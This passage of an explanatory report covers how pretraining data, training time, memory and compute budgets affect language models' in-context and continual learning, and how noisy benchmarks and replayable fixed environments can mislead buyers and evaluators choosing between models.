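Confavreux and colleagues also tested models from the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Several newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama-3-8B and needed more examples. Models may therefore have improved in general without getting better at learning in context, but the comparison used one sequence of examples from one artificial task.

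### How the source of training text affects few-shot accuracy

An earlier study, *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022), found a similar gap in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a mainly Korean language model, on text from different sources. All the versions in the table have 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers measured each version's perplexity (lower is better) on the same texts. The next two columns give accuracy, in per cent, at classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

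| Training text | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity | No examples | 70 examples | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 150 | 152 | 75.3 | 83.5 | 8.2 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 171 | 69.4 | 57.8 | -11.6 |
| Question-and-answer site | 27.0 | 188 | 65.4 | 54.7 | -10.7 |
| Comment threads | 40.7 | 225 | 57.7 | 79.8 | 22.1 |
| Five public collections | 5.9 | 226 | 72.5 | 69.9 | -2.6 |
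| News | 73.1 | 235 | 55.0 | 50.7 | -4.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 549 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 10.8 |

The model trained on online communities had the second-lowest perplexity but did worse with examples than without them. The model trained on comment threads had a higher perplexity, yet examples raised its score by 22 points. The amount of training text doesn't explain such differences. The blog and community models were each trained on 27 billion tokens and had similar perplexities (166 and 170), but their accuracies with examples were 80.3% and 49.9%.

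Within a single training run, perplexity and few-shot accuracy improved together. A developer following one model could easily have concluded that perplexity reliably predicts few-shot accuracy, then used it to compare several models and chosen the wrong one.

Perplexity also had some predictive value across models. Among the seven models, we calculated a rank correlation of 0.68 between lower perplexity and higher accuracy on film reviews after 70 examples, but only 0.07 for sorting news headlines by topic. With seven models, both estimates are very uncertain, so the individual mismatches are better evidence than the overall correlations.

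Models trained only on encyclopedias or only on the question-and-answer site showed little few-shot learning, but a model trained on both could learn from a few examples. After fine-tuning, the differences between models were much smaller, which fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that equal fine-tuning brings rankings closer together. Developers now usually train on broad mixtures of text, so gaps as large as those between single-source models are less likely.

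### How these abilities develop in language models

Researchers can study ordinary pretraining more closely with the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, because the developers released many versions of each model saved during training. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested these models on six tasks. Four used sequences of random tokens, which the models could not have memorised. In the simplest task, a model had to complete a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt.

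This copying ability appeared suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. By the end, every model with at least 410 million parameters copied with more than 90% accuracy. The models had therefore learned a general skill, but they copied tokens that were rare in training less accurately than common ones. This gap narrowed until about step 20,000 and then stayed roughly constant in both large and small models.

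On harder tasks, progress was different. Models gradually got better at translating single words from a few examples until well into the later stages of training, and larger models did better. Another task required models to override a known fact, such as answering that Germany's capital is Ottawa after being told that Canada and Germany have swapped capitals. Scores on this task rose and fell during training. A summary measure such as the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues, which barely changed after the early stages, could miss these later changes.

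Later training can also change how well a model uses the prompt. Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a harder version of copying, with ten random tokens inserted into the sequence. The base model was 93.7% accurate and the instruction-tuned version was 73.0% accurate. But the instruction-tuned version did about as well or slightly better at learning which label goes with which word. So instruction tuning seems to have harmed one skill without making the model worse at using prompts in general.

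Copying didn't fade in the Pythia models, which suggests that long training doesn't inevitably cause the decline seen in the small experiments. But copying a sequence is much easier than learning a new rule, and developers now train models on far more text than Pythia's. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) shows that making real language models memorise additional information can cause learning in the weights to overwrite learning from context. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

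No existing theory explains how the trade-off between recall and learning depends on model size, prompt length, training time and the variety of tasks, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem. Without such a theory, we can't use experiments with a few hundred regression tasks or a single source of text to estimate how large the divergence is in today's frontier models. To measure it, researchers could test successive saved versions of one large model on familiar tasks and on the same tasks with altered rules.

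## Ranking models and interpreting a benchmark score

Suppose a firm is choosing between two models to settle billing disputes. Model A has a 55% chance of getting each dispute right, however many it has handled. Model B starts at 45%, but it keeps notes on its cases, and its chance rises by two percentage points with each dispute. Model A would score ten points higher on a benchmark of separate questions.

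| Disputes handled | B's chance on the latest one | B's average so far | Expected successes, A | Expected successes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 55% | 50% | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 65% | 55% | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 20 | 83% | 64% | 11.00 | 12.80 |

B is as good as A by the sixth dispute, but it needs until the eleventh to make up for its early failures. If B starts $d$ points behind and improves by $s$ points per task, the two averages meet after

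$$n=1+\frac{2d}{s}$$

tasks. A firm with eight disputes should choose A, and a firm with 20 should choose B. If B improved by only one point per dispute, it would need 21 disputes to catch up. Improvement also levels off in practice. If B rose by two points per dispute but stopped at 57%, it would again take 21 disputes.

The comparison depends on how many similar tasks the model handles before it loses its notes. If the system starts afresh with each customer, and each customer has five disputes, B averages 49% and never catches up, even over 10,000 disputes. However, the firm could first let B practise on ten disputes that its staff have already settled, and B would then start real work at 65%.

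Memory also costs money. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 review, the number of uses needed to break even is the extra cost of building the memory divided by the saving on each later use, assuming equal quality and no upkeep. If summarising old disputes costs $50 and saves 25 cents of computing per new dispute, the firm breaks even after 200 new disputes.

### Real models that trade places

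Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five models series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. The models either kept their files and conversation from earlier problems or started each problem afresh. When they started afresh, Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.9 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.3. With their earlier work available, Opus averaged about 79.0 and Sonnet about 77.9, so the gap shrank from almost ten points to about one.

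Experience also helped more when the models had less time. Averaged over the five models, earlier work raised the best score by 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline, because models without it had mostly caught up by experimenting. A buyer who needs quick results therefore has more reason to pay for memory.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Gemini 3 Flash learned more than Google's more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both kept their full history in the prompt, Flash achieved 16.4% of its remaining possible improvement, and Pro achieved 6.2%. Flash also scored higher with experience and cost half as much per run.

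Keeping earlier work can also make a model perform worse. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 40 ordinary tasks in one continuous session. On one set of phone-assistant tasks, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same when each task started afresh (70.9% and 70.1%). In continuous sessions, DeepSeek lost between 5.3 and 6.3 points on each of three sets of tasks, while GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3 points of its earlier scores on average.

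Some failures came from reusing flawed work. In one session, a model wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts and reused it in later tasks. Across three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. Froger and colleagues didn't design these tasks to teach anything, so the results mainly show how well models handle material from earlier tasks.

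### Which score suits which use

Static accuracy is the right score for one-off work, as long as the test questions resemble the job and the test uses the same prompt the buyer will use. If the buyer plans to include worked examples, the test should include them too.

For repeated work with memory, the buyer needs the model's average score over the number of tasks expected between memory resets. The final score is a better guide only if early failures do little harm, for instance because the model can practise on old cases. A large gain in score alone isn't a reason to choose a model.

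When choosing a model to fine-tune, what matters is its score after training. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) suggests choosing the model that scores highest beforehand, to avoid training every candidate. On one test of questions about tables, Mistral scored 18.0 before training, ahead of OLMo (14.3) and Phi (13.0), and a fine-tuned Mistral also had the best result. But with three models, the early leader would finish first a third of the time by chance, and in the experiments that gave 61 models equal fine-tuning, some models changed rank greatly.

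A short trial run is probably a safer guide. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs from features of the training data and a brief standard run. These predictions were better than extrapolations from the early part of training. All the runs used the same model, so the study supports using trial runs to choose data and settings, but it didn't test them for choosing between models.

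### Choosing between near equals

A benchmark can rank a wide range of models well and still be almost useless for choosing between two similar ones. Suppose benchmark scores correlate at $r = 0.9$ with final level after practice, and both measures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $s$ of 15 points. If one model leads another by $d$ points on the benchmark, the probability that it also finishes higher is

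$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{s\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The probability is 97% for a 20-point lead, 83% for a 10-point lead and 58% for a 2-point lead.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company. The benchmark's ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with a ranking based on real changes. But the benchmark's second-place model came fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place had almost the same score.

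Benchmarks tend to be least helpful for comparing the strongest models, which are often the ones buyers choose between. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that each of five benchmarks gave the least information about the models at the top of its range. On one benchmark, where the models all had similar ability, the correlation between accuracy and estimated capability was only 0.21.

Luck can also affect which model ranks higher when scores are close. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run the researchers used. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons seemed to show a statistically significant difference, when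 only about 5% should have.

Repeated runs reduce this kind of luck, but they don't show how a model would do on other tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of computer use, one model fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six tasks in none. Its average score of 87% hardly changed from run to run, but its score on 50 new tasks of the same kind could easily be five points higher or lower.

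A confidence interval for a benchmark score has to allow for the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of models that operate phone apps. The 95% intervals calculated from variation between runs alone contained the true score only 17% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for differences between tasks, and between versions of the same task, contained it 95% of the time.

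A ranking can look stable even when neighbouring models are too close to tell apart. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) is a test with 899 questions. Using only half of them changed the order of the top ten models little (an average Kendall's tau of 0.89), but even the full test couldn't reliably separate models less than about two points apart. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) calculates the probability that one model is better than another, which is more useful to a buyer than a list of ranks.

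Rates of learning are even harder to measure. If the firm tested B on one series of 20 disputes, its estimate of B's improvement per dispute would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, almost as large as the true rate of 2 points. The firm would need about seven series to have an 80% chance of detecting that B improves at all. To detect B's nine-point advantage over A in average success, it would need about 23 series for each model.

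### What a fair test of learning needs

The tasks must contain something that the models haven't already learned. In one part of *Continual Learning Bench*, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and using fewer earns a higher score. A model that remembers what the names mean needs fewer searches. Halfway through, some of the names change, so the model also has to discard outdated information.

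*Continual Learning Bench* requires every task to have low initial performance, a hidden pattern that its problems share, and feedback from which a model can work out the pattern. A task can meet these conditions and still be too hard. In one set of medical studies, experts thought the pattern was learnable, but no system found it, so those tasks can't show which model learns best.

A fair test also needs a control without experience, as in *ContinualSkillBench*. Because memory also gives a model more text to read and often more computation, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends three further comparisons:

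- The model gets its complete history, to check whether a memory method does more than lengthen the prompt.
- The model can search a fixed set of documents, to check whether accumulating experience adds anything.
- The model without memory gets the same amount of computation, to check whether extra computation explains the gain.

Another useful control is to give models irrelevant experience. On one series of forecasting problems, Qin and colleagues gave models notes from related problems, notes from unrelated problems or no notes. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated notes improved the final results about as much as related ones. Specific lessons about forecasting therefore can't explain most of any benefit, which may have come from general advice on how to work, for example.

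Both conditions must use the same harness and computing budget. Changing the harness can create or remove a gain. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual. The table shows how much this raised their average scores, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Increase in score |
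|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so testing with a small budget can understate the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets.

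If the model with experience has a larger budget than the control, its apparent gain may come from the extra computation. Even with equal budgets, the two may use different amounts. In the continuous sessions of Froger and colleagues, models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens than they did on separate tasks, although they had longer histories to read. Researchers should therefore report how many tokens the models read and wrote, as well as the budget.

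Researchers need to measure a model's starting level with a separate set of questions, so that luck and remembered answers don't distort the gain. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) avoids repetition in a program-repair test. Each of the test's 12 rounds has four tasks for learning and four for testing. The names, programs and test cases vary, but tasks of the same type always need the same kind of repair. Researchers could make a starting test in the same way.

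Researchers should also report the whole learning curve, because a gain can reverse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes one experiment in which a model answered the same 50 questions after its memory system had processed different numbers of training dialogues. Its score was 7.1 points higher than without memory after 64 dialogues, but 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. Someone who tested it only after 64 dialogues would have concluded that the memory helped. Buyers can also use the full curve to calculate average performance over the number of tasks they expect.

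### How a test of adaptation becomes static

A test measures learning only while its content is new. Once the rules of a game are public, they can end up in the training data of later models. As a result, those models may start at a higher level and show a smaller gain, and their scores may increasingly reflect recall.

A test can become static even if it seems to require a model to observe and react. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful attempts at operating a computer or phone. They wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated the recorded clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The table compares the percentage of tasks completed.

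| Benchmark | Environment | Leading model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Same every time | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | Same every time | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld | Varies | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The script can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success to record. If a model completes a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

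$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the environment never changes, a script that replays the successful attempt will succeed every time. The script's expected score is therefore 83%, even though it can't respond to anything on the screen.

D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to prevent this. It varies the task's details, the app's data and appearance, and the starting screen, which gives more than 3.2 million combinations. The script still completed a few simple tasks, such as opening a contact list, where the right button was always in the same place.

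A test of learning has to vary more than the appearance of its tasks. If every version of a game has the same hidden rule, a model that already knows the rule can do well even when the screens look different. Using new, private rules for each round of testing would prevent this, although developers could still train models on similar games.

### The cost of testing

Learning tests are expensive because each model needs long series of tasks, a control run without experience and several repetitions. Qin and colleagues repeated their comparison for only one of their five models because repeating it for all five would have cost too much. Small differences between the other models' gains may therefore be noise.

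D'Oro and colleagues accept that testing in varied environments takes far more resources than testing in fixed ones, but argue that saving resources doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Many runs on one fixed version give a precise score for that version, but a buyer needs to know how the model will do in all the conditions it may meet. Researchers also don't have to test every combination of conditions. DigiWorld runs each of its 387 tasks 20 times, and the resulting 7,740 runs per model take a few hours on many machines at once.

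This reply is convincing for short tasks. A company can also afford *Continual Learning Bench*, which costs between $7.60 and $62.80 per full run, or about $38 to $314 for five. The reply is less convincing for very long tasks, because one pass through the 12-hour tasks in *EdgeBench* takes 1,608 hours of running time per model.

Buyers can save money by using static benchmarks to rule out much weaker models, then testing how well the rest learn. They should keep the shortlist fairly broad, since Sonnet 4.6 started almost ten points behind Opus 5 and nearly caught up.

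### Low scores in safety evaluations

A score from a single attempt with a small token budget can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. McFadyen and colleagues included results from 71 hacking exercises in which models learned whether they had succeeded and could try again. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped much earlier would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do with them.

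The study covers larger budgets, feedback and repeated attempts. It does not cover worked examples or fine-tuning, which can also raise a low score, so an evaluator concerned about them should test the model after giving it the examples or training an attacker could provide.
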